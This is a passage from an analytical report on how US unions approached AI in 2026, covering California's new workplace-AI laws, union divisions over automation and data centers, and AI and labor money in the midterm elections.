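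The construction unions' agreements carry a different risk from the teachers' agreements. The construction unions' partners are also their members' customers, so both sides want more building, and the drawbacks fall mainly on people outside the agreement. The teachers' partners sell products to the schools that employ AFT members, and some of those products might eventually do part of a teacher's job.

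### Bargaining over AI or keeping it out

Unions also differ over whether some work should be closed to AI. AFSCME mostly wants to bargain over it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), AFSCME insists that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning employers must negotiate over it if the union asks. State and local employers argue that it is a management right, which would let them decide alone. A city that won this argument could install software to score its caseworkers without first negotiating with their union.

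AFSCME's one firm limit is that AI should not make decisions about people's rights. The AFT has several, including its elementary school ban, and says it will defend workers who refuse to use unsafe or untested systems.

The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, take the hardest line on automation. They want to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board, according to Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026). Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said the whole point of a robotaxi is "to get rid of the driver."

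These positions mostly depend on what the technology does to the job. Screenwriters and caseworkers can use AI and still be employed, so their unions have something to bargain over. A self-driving truck replaces the driver, whose union can then negotiate only severance or retraining. Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell, told Bomey that many unions will support technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs, but want nothing to do with it if it replaces them.

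### The economic case against union influence

One good reason for employers and economists to worry about unions' power over new technology is that it can discourage investment. Suppose a hospital pays $10 million for software that will save $2 million a year for seven years. Ignoring interest, it gains $4 million. But if the union waits until the software is running and then wins a third of the savings in higher pay, the hospital keeps only about $9.3 million of the savings and loses money. A hospital that expects this won't buy the software, and neither patients nor workers will benefit. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

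The usual answer is to agree on the split beforehand. If the hospital and the union share the $4 million that remains after costs, both gain. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* similarly argues that unions do best by "growing the pie" and taking a fair share rather than by preventing change. AFSCME adds that workers know their own jobs, so leaving them out produces systems that don't work and waste public money. This last argument is plausible for software that helps people do their jobs, but it doesn't address software that works well and leaves the employer needing fewer people.

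Another objection is that unions protect current workers in ways that harm other people. A safety operator in every self-driving truck would preserve drivers' jobs but raise prices for customers. If the trucks are safer without a human in control, delaying them would also lead to more deaths. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, calls trucking "a very dangerous job" and the Teamsters' campaign misguided. Finn replies that companies are endangering the public by removing drivers.

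Evidence about crashes could settle that part of the dispute. If driverless trucks prove clearly safer, the Teamsters would have to defend the operator rule as a way to save jobs rather than as a safety measure. They could still argue that drivers shouldn't bear most of the losses from a change that benefits everyone else, but compensating and retraining drivers would cost less than keeping an unnecessary person in every cab.

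The AFT and AFSCME both want taxes on the industry to help pay for such support. Unlike a union contract, a tax could also help people who have no union. Shuler has been less enthusiastic about another way of sharing the gains, a proposal for AI companies to give the federal government part of their stock. She told Mueller that this hadn't "necessarily been our vision."

How much harm unions could do depends on whether they use contracts or laws. If a contract makes a company too inefficient, the union's members will eventually lose work, so the union has a reason to be careful. Contracts are also unlikely to slow the whole economy much, because so few private-sector workers are in unions. A law applies to every employer, so a bad one could do more damage, and competition wouldn't correct it. The economic objections are therefore strongest against laws that forbid a use of AI outright, and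 much weaker against rules such as requiring human review before a dismissal.

### How the split affects politicians

The disagreements do little direct harm to the federation's campaign for rules on employers. An electrician loses nothing if California limits the software that warehouses use to dismiss people. In the published accounts, no affiliate defended such software in Minneapolis, so a governor who vetoes such a bill can't easily claim that labor was divided over it.

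Data centers let politicians present themselves as supporters of both AI and labor without restricting how any employer uses the technology. In June, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, attended the groundbreaking for an Oracle and OpenAI data center with McGarvey and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Pennsylvania, State Senator Katie Muth told Levy that she struggled to get fellow Democrats to support her bill regulating data centers because unions were backing another bill, which she considers weaker.

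The split also puts the federation at odds with many of the voters it hopes to win. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had championed data centers but halted new approvals in August as opposition grew. Shuler wants to use public anger at technology companies to elect candidates who will regulate them, but some of her largest affiliates are helping those companies calm that anger.

At the convention, delegates told politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. The construction unions' partnerships suggest that in practice a candidate can side with both, by approving data centers built with union labor and delaying rules on surveillance and dismissals. To prevent this, the electricians and plumbers would have to reject a candidate who offers their members years of work, and Resolution 7 does not require them to.

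## September 2026: California's laws on AI at work

The California legislature finished its 2026 session on August 31, four days after TIME published its profile of Shuler. In the session's last two days, it passed four bills sponsored by the state's union federation, and Newsom signed them on September 30, the deadline. Unlike his May executive order, these laws bind private employers, but they are much narrower than the unions' original bills.

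| Law | Main rule | Employers it covers | Penalty | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal by software alone; a person must corroborate a decision that rests mainly on software | Private and public | $500 per violation | July 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs, closures and relocations must explain AI's part when it is a substantial cause | Those with 75 or more people at a site | Up to $500 a day, as under the existing law | January 1, 2027 |
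| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Private and public | Up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1331 | No surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms, with exceptions | Private and public | Up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |

SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331 also exempt some aircraft and defense work under federal rules or contracts. Only SB 947 sets its own start date, so the others follow California's default of January 1.

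### A dismissal under SB 947

SB 947 keeps SB 7's definition of an automated decision system, which is roughly any software whose scores or recommendations help decide what happens to people. Employers may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily," a person must corroborate the decision, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

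Suppose in August 2027 a warehouse's software scores its packers on speed, ranks one of them last and recommends dismissal. The warehouse can't let the software decide alone. If a manager treats the ranking as the main reason, someone has to check it. The law lists evidence the reviewer may use, including supervisors' evaluations, the packer's personnel file and interviews with witnesses, but the reviewer may use the data behind the ranking instead. A reviewer could therefore confirm from the same scanner records that the packer handled the fewest boxes, and approve the dismissal.

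That check would catch an arithmetic error but probably not a faulty scanner, or a supervisor who kept giving the packer the heaviest boxes.

The law bars the warehouse from using a ranking that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A conscientious reviewer could stop the dismissal because speed figures that ignore the weight of the boxes are arguably incomplete. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to have training, spend a minimum amount of time, or be independent of the manager who wants to dismiss the packer.

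When the warehouse dismisses the packer, it must also give the packer a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the warehouse relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, name someone to contact, and explain that retaliation is illegal. The dismissed packer can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the software used, but has no right to appeal.

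As with SB 7, the manager could avoid these rules by claiming not to have relied primarily on the ranking, but SB 947 makes that claim harder to defend. Once the state shows in an enforcement case that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A warehouse whose only record of poor performance is the ranking would struggle to prove either.

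This provision has a drafting flaw, however. It applies when an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision," while the rest of the law refers to discipline or termination. "Deactivation" usually means cutting off an app-based contractor, and the word seems to be left over from a version that covered contractors. An employer's lawyer could argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift when the employer dismisses someone, though a court might well reject this, since dismissing someone for slow work is a form of discipline.

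As under SB 7, the packer can't sue and has to rely on the state to bring a case. The $500 penalty is also a weak deterrent. If a proper review costs $100 of a supervisor's time, the penalty alone makes skipping reviews more expensive than doing them only if the state catches more than one violation in five. Courts can add punitive damages and attorney's fees, so a company that skips hundreds of reviews takes a larger risk than one that skips a few.

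### What changed after the SB 7 veto

Senator McNerney introduced SB 947 on February 2, two days before the union leaders' news conference in Sacramento. The law firm Crowell & Moring described it as an updated version of SB 7 that addressed the concerns in Newsom's veto letter. The legislature then cut it further.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before using the software | At least 30 days | None |
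| Human review | Had to gather other relevant information | May rely on the software's own data |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the previous 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or primary input | No such limit; reviews can help corroborate a decision |
| Independent contractors | Included | Left out |
| Worker's right to sue | None | None |

SB 947 no longer includes the notices or the limit on customer ratings that Newsom had complained about in SB 7. His stated objections to SB 7 did not include its coverage of contractors. SB 947 still applied to deactivations in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), so contractors were removed from the bill late. Their removal was a serious loss for the Teamsters, who co-sponsored the bill, because app-based drivers are among the people most likely to lose their work to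 an automated decision.

Amendments also weakened the bill's enforcement provisions. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill would at first have let workers sue for damages and required the labor commissioner to enforce the law. The final text allows but does not require the commissioner to enforce it.

"It should be a stronger bill," Lorena Gonzalez told CalMatters in its first report on the signing, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). She still thought it was worth having the central principle that no one should suffer "the indignity of being fired or disciplined by a robot" without human oversight.

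The cuts may have won some votes. The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 to 14, with eight more votes in favor than SB 7 received and one fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

SB 947 still gives unions the bargaining leverage that SB 7 would have, because it has the same conditions for waiving the law in a contract.

### From 90 days' notice to an extra page

SB 951 changed even more. It began as a separate law on "technological displacement," with longer notice and a lower threshold than the state's WARN rules. Employers would have had to give 90 days' notice before AI or automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to LegiList's *SB 951*. The March 26 version also barred employers from discharging affected workers during those 90 days. It required employers to tell the government when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI,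 according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026).

By June 22, amendments had cut the bill's notice period to 60 days and raised its threshold to 50 workers in a month. The bill also applied only to layoffs caused "in whole" by automation, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), which would have exempted almost any employer able to name a second reason. In August, Assembly amendments limited the hiring-notice requirement to contractors and large employers, according to the California Hospital Association's *SB 951*.

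The final law drops the separate layoff notice and the hiring notice. Employers that already have to file a WARN notice must now add information if AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part." The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) requires them to give the number, occupations and location of those layoffs, the job functions they will automate, and the type of technology. They must also put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice.

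If a call center with 100 employees replaced 30 of them with a chatbot, those workers would have had three months' warning under the original bill. They get none under the law, because California doesn't count a layoff of fewer than 50 people as a mass layoff. If the call center replaced 60 workers, they would get the same 60 days' notice as before, with a fuller explanation.

SB 951 is mainly a law about information, so its value depends on whether employers are candid. It doesn't define "substantial part," and the employer makes the initial judgment. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity can blame weak sales instead of AI. That will be harder if it has just told investors that AI lets it manage with fewer people, because the state could compare the two statements.

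Honest notices would give policymakers useful information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), policymakers lacked reliable data on when and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. California's unemployment tracker can detect a surge in claims but not its cause. The state employment department must now publish summaries of the AI notices, including a statewide one every quarter.

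The department must also report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The report may, but doesn't have to, recommend requiring notice from employers that permanently stop hiring for a job because of AI. The unions had asked for a duty on employers rather than a study.

### Emotions, brain data and bathrooms

AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect their neural data. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines neural data as information from measuring activity in the nervous system. A headband that reads a worker's brain signals to measure concentration would collect such data.

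Emotion software is more common, and the ban may be harder to apply to it. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told CalMatters that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with technology meant to score her empathy. If the software infers her feelings from her voice, AB 1883 should forbid it. But her employer could argue that it rates service by measuring how she sounds to patients, though her hoarseness would cause the same problem either way.

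Under a loosely worded clause, the law also "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety." This could mean only that ordinary safety cameras remain legal, but an employer might read it as permission to monitor a truck driver for signs of anger, as long as the purpose is to prevent crashes.

The broader May version of the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) would also have banned inferences from a person's gait, restricted facial recognition, and stopped employers from using surveillance to infer who was engaging in legally protected activity such as organizing. SB 947 covers only part of that last subject. It forbids employers to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their rights, so an employer that merely predicts who might join a union doesn't seem to violate it. Losing the AB 1883 provision on protected activity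 may hurt a union trying to organize a warehouse more than any other deletion in the package.

AB 1331 also shrank. An earlier version protected various employee-only areas and barred employers from collecting data on how often workers used them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The final law protects only bathrooms. Employees may leave tracking devices outside unless they must stay available during breaks, but employers can require them to carry a badge or alarm that has no AI and records no sound or video.

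The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) also lets employers check their tools for the "one-time entry and exit of bathrooms." A warehouse can apparently still record how long a packer spends in the bathroom and count that time against the packer's speed. California already prohibited employers from recording audio or video in restrooms, so the new law mostly adds protection from other kinds of tracking. Most of its rules apply whether or not a device uses AI, although the California federation describes it as a ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms.

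### Seven bills out of nine

The headline on CalMatters' first report, that labor got only some of what it demanded, was soon out of date, because Newsom was still acting on bills that evening. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, the revised version, counted seven signatures on a slate of nine union-backed AI bills. Newsom vetoed the other two, both on health care:

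- SB 903 would have stopped AI systems from providing or advertising therapy, and set standards for how mental health professionals use AI. Its author's release, Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few providers and that more people were turning to chatbots. That shortage is a reason to worry about untested chatbots, but also a reason to hesitate before banning them.
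- AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. Medical facilities would also have had to tell staff that they could override the software, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026).

SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost noted that Newsom's announcement that day did not mention either bill.

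He did sign AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. It preserves licensed professionals' right to use their own judgment when software advises them on a patient's care. But without AB 2575, a nurse who gets a worse schedule after using that judgment has less protection than the union wanted.

Seven out of nine overstates what unions won, because it covers only the bills that reached Newsom, and Gonzalez had talked about two dozen in February. Another workplace surveillance bill, SB 238, stalled in an Assembly committee after its author canceled a July hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2026). The count also ignores changes made to the bills before they reached Newsom, so a signature on SB 951 counts as a win even though most of the original bill is gone.

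Some of the strictest measures attracted less attention. Earlier in September, Newsom signed SB 928, which prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. He also signed AB 1609, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists all three as sponsored or supported by labor. They protect particular jobs more directly than SB 947 or SB 951 does, so they are more open to the objection that they preserve work at the public's or customers' expense.

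### Why Newsom signed

The evidence of union influence is better here than for the May order. The unions had asked for these particular bills, and Shuler urged Newsom in a September letter to sign all nine, calling them "a floor." His announcement of the May order had quoted only himself and his wife, but the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) quoted Gonzalez on the four bills and showed Newsom signing legislation alongside labor leaders. This suggests that he cared what unions thought.

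But Newsom might have signed SB 947 without any threat, because it no longer contained the provisions he had criticized. He was also using AI to draw a contrast with Trump, who had announced the day before that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Newsom attacked the lack of federal regulation at an hourlong press event, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He also ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" after Trump told diplomats to use "super intelligence."

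Steve Smith, a spokesperson for the AFL-CIO, told Johnson it was too soon to discuss endorsing Newsom. That month Newsom had visited South Carolina, which Johnson describes as the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary, but he had not said whether he would run.

### Employers' objections

Employers opposed the package until the end. Shuler said the bills had survived "a massive corporate lobbying campaign and millions of dollars spent to defeat them." The California Hospital Association opposed SB 951 and AB 1883 as part of a coalition. According to the association's *AB 1883*, the latter bill lost its private right to sue in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

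The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to SB 7 partly because it could cover minor decisions and, in earlier versions, expose employers to private lawsuits. Those objections apply much less to SB 947. An employer that uses software to set shifts doesn't have to send a notice, and one that never disciplines people based mainly on a score has almost no new obligations. Employers that comply with SB 947's notice rules also don't have to follow substantially similar rules in most other state laws.

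SB 947 still burdens employers. It has no exemption for small businesses, so a five-employee shop with a cheap scheduling app that flags lateness has to understand what "primarily" means. A larger company will probably want to document every dismissal that involved software, in case it later has to prove how much the software influenced the decision.

Another objection is that the law holds software to a higher standard than managers. Most private employers in California can dismiss someone without giving a reason. SB 947 requires corroboration and notice if a warehouse dismisses a packer based on an accurate software record of their work, but not if it does so because a supervisor dislikes them. This could encourage some employers to trust a supervisor's prejudices over better evidence.

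When he was promoting SB 7, McNerney answered that some of these systems had already led employers to fire people by mistake. He counted more than 550 products for monitoring and managing workers, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Gonzalez said more bluntly, "Bosses should have souls." Scale is the better reason for treating software differently. A prejudiced supervisor harms the people on one shift, but a bad formula can harm thousands of people at every employer that buys the product, and none of them can see it happening to the others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) also notes that these systems work at a scale far beyond human ability.

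That is a good argument for checking the formula, but under SB 947 reviewers check individual dismissals instead. A reviewer who sees only one packer's records may never notice that the software undercounts the work of everyone who handles heavy boxes.

### Beyond California

Unions hope other states will copy the package. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts federation, called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace" and urged her own state to act. Whether California was first depends on what counts as meaningful. Illinois passed a law in 2024 against discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, and in 2025 New York began asking employers whether automation had contributed to the layoffs they reported in WARN notices. The case for calling California first is stronger for its rule on corroborating dismissals than for its layoff disclosures.

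The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could challenge any of these measures in court, and Congress could still override them. SB 947 is severable, so if a court strikes down one part, the rest can survive.

Weak enforcement could also undermine SB 947. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, six months before the law takes effect, so a labor commissioner serving under his successor will decide how many warehouses to investigate.

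## November 2026: AI in the midterm elections

Americans voted in the midterm elections on November 3, about five weeks after Newsom signed California's laws on AI at work. Shuler had hoped to make AI at work one of the issues in the elections. Voters chose every member of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans and will have at least 253 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026).

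Unions had worked hard for that result, and the AFL-CIO took credit for it the next day. In TIME, Friess had described two aims, which were 16 million union voters and a litmus test on AI-related job losses. These need separate checks because union members could turn out in record numbers for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Who counts toward the 16 million

The target is larger than the number of employed union members in the country because it also counts their families. Shuler included the families when she announced the target at the June convention, according to Gruenberg (2026) in *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*, but TIME left them out. People's World's *Unions to mobilize army of 22,500 election workers by July 3* (2026) describes the target as adding two million voters from union households to the 14 million who voted in 2022.

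Unions had about 14 million members in 2021, so nearly all of them would have had to vote to reach the 2022 number on their own. Both numbers are realistic if they include family members, such as a nurse's husband or an electrician's adult daughter. Shuler doesn't seem to have specified whether they also include families in unions outside the federation, such as the Teamsters.

The AFL-CIO explained its interest in turnout in a presentation on the 2026 races. It said the three closest Senate contests of 2024, in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, were decided by a combined 63,000 votes, while 493,000 union members and relatives in those states did not vote. Fortune (2026) noted that union members make up an above-average share of voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Nevada.

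The comparison overstates the power of turnout, because union families don't all vote the same way. Kamala Harris won union households by only eight points in 2024, according to CNBC polling in EconoTimes' *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections* (2026). At that margin, turning out all 493,000 nonvoters would have given Democrats a net gain of about 39,000 votes across three states, so unions also had to change how their members voted.

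### The campaign from June to October

Shuler planned to have 1,500 people in place by July 3, each of whom would recruit 15 more, for a total of 22,500. The target for Labor Day was 180,000. A separate group of 50,000 "election protectors" would guard voting and counting in key states. She did not announce a budget for the plan.

Shuler expected AI to be "the driving issue" in the election. She told Mueller in June that the federation would run a "comprehensive campaign" on it, using its local labor councils to send members to their state legislatures and then to the polls. She had reason to think members would respond, since the federation had surveyed more than 1,200 workers and found that 95% opposed using AI to hire, fire or set pay, according to the National Press Club.

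By September, Shuler was emphasizing issues other than AI. In her annual State of the Unions address on September 1, she summed up members' view of the economy as "shit's too expensive" and cited a poll in which 94% of workers said costs were too high. She also attacked Trump's war on Iran and Democrats who "cozy up" to corporations. *State of the Unions* (Gruenberg, 2026), a news story about the speech, doesn't mention AI. She may have brought it up, since the story isn't a transcript, but it was evidently not her main theme.

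The cost of living was probably the better subject for a campaign. A worker notices grocery prices every week, but may never learn that software helped decide who got a promotion. Opposing AI in a survey is also easy, and a campaign can't tell from 95% agreement how many people would change their vote over the issue.

In October, Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026) described a clash between Shuler and Trump over AI. The Swedish magazine set her warning that AI was the biggest threat to working people beside his claim that such fears were a hoax. This was not a direct exchange, however, because her remarks match those she made at the National Press Club in April. The two were also talking about different dangers. Trump was calling fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, as the Associated Press had reported in September, whereas Shuler was worried about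 dismissals, injuries and surveillance.

Trump and Shuler disagree about AI policy. Trump says the country needs AI for economic growth and to compete with China. In April, Shuler said she would hold politicians accountable for whether they sided with "workers or big money," whether they were "Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump." By June she had given up on the White House, telling Mueller that Trump wasn't interested in meaningful protections and that states were "really where the game is." They are closer on data centers. Trump said in October that towns that refuse them are choosing poverty, and Shuler, for different reasons, also opposes a moratorium.

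### How a litmus test works

Unions typically send a questionnaire to candidates for Congress who want labor's endorsement. It might ask whether a candidate would vote against overriding state AI laws and would require a person to review automated dismissals. Union delegates then interview the candidate and vote, and labor federations often require a two-thirds majority to endorse. A candidate who wins the vote can expect mailings to union members, donations from affiliated unions' political funds, and volunteers.

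AI would be a litmus test only if candidates who gave the wrong answers lost the endorsement. Adding two AI questions to a list of forty would be a much weaker test.

No candidate is publicly known to have gained or lost the AFL-CIO's support over AI in 2026. Unions don't always publish their questionnaires, so a local council could have refused to endorse someone without attracting attention. But a federation trying to pressure politicians has strong reason to publicize such a refusal, because it can influence other candidates only if they hear about it. The best-known threat is still the one made to Newsom in February, which concerned an election two years away.

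Unions put conditions on their help. In Texas, the Communications Workers of America asked candidates to commit to a "Contract with Working Texans," and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, signed it. Across the country, unions were unusually willing to back candidates who refused corporate donations and challenged the Democratic establishment, according to Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for 'Many vs. Mighty' Midterms* (2026). Its list of the issues unions championed includes public health insurance for everyone, a higher minimum wage, immigrant rights and taxing the rich, but not AI.

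In 2026, unions therefore came closest to judging candidates by who paid for their campaigns. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), told the June convention to stop "throwing our money" to the Democrats' national campaign committees and to support union members running for office. Shuler made a similar demand in her September speech. A candidate who refuses corporate money might be freer to regulate AI, but that refusal doesn't commit the candidate to a position on software that fires warehouse workers.

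Since the election, some unions have shown that they will confront powerful Democrats. The Machinists and the Office and Professional Employees International Union called on Chuck Schumer to step down as the party's Senate leader. Brian Bryant, the Machinists' president, demanded "sweeping economic policy changes." If a bill to override state AI laws comes to a vote in the new Congress, the vote will give unions a clearer litmus test than any questionnaire, because every member will have a record on it.

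### What the AI industry spent

The AI industry spent its election money mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

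Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go toward elections. Some of the $79 million therefore supported AI regulation, though not necessarily the workplace rules that unions want.

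The networks' biggest fight was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on the safety of advanced AI models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

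After the primaries, the industry largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

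Candidates with close ties to labor faced far more money from the cryptocurrency industry than from the AI industry. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million, roughly $170 million of it from crypto, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The industries share some investors, including Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, which has also been a major funder of Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC. But the dispute in those races was over financial regulation, so a win for labor there does not show how voters viewed AI.

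| Race | Technology money | Labor connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | AI: over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | None prominent | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | AI: $4.8 million for Graham | None prominent | Graham lost |
| Montana House seat | AI: $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Opponent Sam Forstag is vice president of a union local | Forstag won |
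| Ohio Senate | Crypto: $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown is a longtime ally of unions | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | Crypto: almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn led a strike at Kellogg's | Osborn lost, 44% to 50% |

Montana appears to be the clearest case of AI money being spent on a race with a union candidate. Fain had named Forstag, a firefighter who parachutes into remote wildfires, as someone unions should support. But $590,428 is a modest sum for a competitive House race, and Democrats were winning such races across the country.

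The AFL-CIO reports its effort mostly in numbers of people and conversations, so it is hard to compare in dollars. The federation says its volunteers reached nearly 15 million voters after Labor Day through home visits, phone calls and workplace outreach. That figure counts people contacted and is separate from the goal for people voting. In Michigan, the UAW said it recruited more than 1,000 volunteers, who knocked on 100,000 doors and made 500,000 calls.

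"We can't outspend them," Shuler said in September, and labor certainly couldn't outspend wealthy donors as a whole. She put contributions from the 50 largest donors to congressional campaigns at $1.6 billion, about 20 times what the AI super PACs spent. But affiliated unions and their political funds also spend money on elections, so contrasting billionaires' advertising with workers' canvassing leaves out part of labor's campaign.

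AI money may have been useful despite the losses. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donation is more likely to earn a future legislator's goodwill than to change the result. It had just over $20 million left afterward. But most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

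### How union households voted

Democrats won union households by 22 points in the CNBC Voter Poll, compared with Harris's eight points in 2024 and the party's 16 in 2020. The AFL-CIO cited exit polls showing a 21-point margin (Gruenberg, 2026, *AFL-CIO*). In Michigan, where Harris had won union households by ten points, Abdul El-Sayed won them by 25 in the Senate race and Jocelyn Benson by 27 in the governor's race.

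The change in how union households voted probably helped Democrats more than any rise in turnout. If 14 million people from those households had voted at Harris's margin, Democrats would have led among them by about 1.1 million votes. At the 2026 margin, the lead would have been about 3.1 million, and another two million voters would have added only 440,000 to it.

The change is harder to credit to unions because many other groups also shifted toward Democrats. White women went from favoring Republican House candidates by 11 points in 2024 to favoring Democrats by six, and the Republican lead among voters without college degrees fell from 13 points to two, according to Mesa. The 14-point gain among union households is in the same range. These comparisons are rough, since they use different polls and the union figure measures change from a presidential race. Still, they suggest that much of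 the gain would have happened without the AFL-CIO's campaign.

Shuler nevertheless said, "This blue wave is union-made." The federation also counted a record 639 union members elected to public office, according to Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026). They include Bob Brooks, a firefighter and union president from Pennsylvania, and Brian Poindexter, an ironworker from Ohio, who are both going to Congress. Such lawmakers may be more receptive to rules on AI at work because they know what a grievance or a dismissal involves, though they won't necessarily vote for any particular bill.

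The AFL-CIO does not appear to have published a count to compare with the 16 million. It said union voters made up 15% of the electorate, which it called a historic high. That is doubtful unless it meant only recent elections, because the share of workers in unions was twice as high in 1983. The CNBC poll put union households at about 17% of voters.

Either share would make the goal plausible. At 15%, a total turnout of about 107 million would produce 16 million union voters, and roughly 110 million Americans voted in the 2022 midterms. But with that many voters, a one-point error in the union share changes the count by more than a million people, so a poll can't reliably show whether the federation added two million voters or none.

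Better evidence should arrive in the spring of 2027, when the Census Bureau would normally publish its large survey on voting in the midterms. Researchers can combine the survey's answers on voting with those on union membership, but the union questions go only to people with jobs, so retired members would be missing. The AFL-CIO could produce its own count sooner by matching its lists of members and their families to state records of who voted.

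### Whether voters were thinking about AI

Before the election, 83% of union members in the federation's own survey were enthusiastic about voting, ten points more than in 2022. Gruenberg (2026) pointed out in *Voter enthusiasm among union members soars this time around* that the memo on the results didn't cover which issues were responsible, and guessed that they were the economy, the Iran war and corruption.

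In the AP Voter Poll of about 79,500 people, 44% said they had used their House vote to oppose Trump, about two-thirds thought his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly a third called the war crucial to their choice. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses to economic issues. Fear of losing a job to AI could be part of voters' unhappiness with the economy, but these results don't separate it from other concerns, such as the price of gas.

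The individual races don't isolate the issue either, because neither was a clear choice between a candidate who wanted protections for workers and one who opposed them. Bores and Lasher agreed that AI needed safety rules, and their contest was more about the models themselves than about employers. In South Carolina, Andrews's nickname for Graham attacked him over data centers, and a Democrat already needed an unusually bad year for Republicans to win a Senate race there.

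In the AFL-CIO's published victory statement, Shuler said working people had elected candidates who would lower costs, raise wages and put a check on the administration. The statement contained no claim of a mandate on AI, although she had predicted five months earlier that AI would drive the election.

On the same day, voters rejected the industry's side in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, by the count Stan cites. Those votes show intense local opposition to a visible part of the AI industry, but a resident worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on automated dismissals. The AFL-CIO also can't easily claim the results as victories, because Shuler opposes a moratorium.

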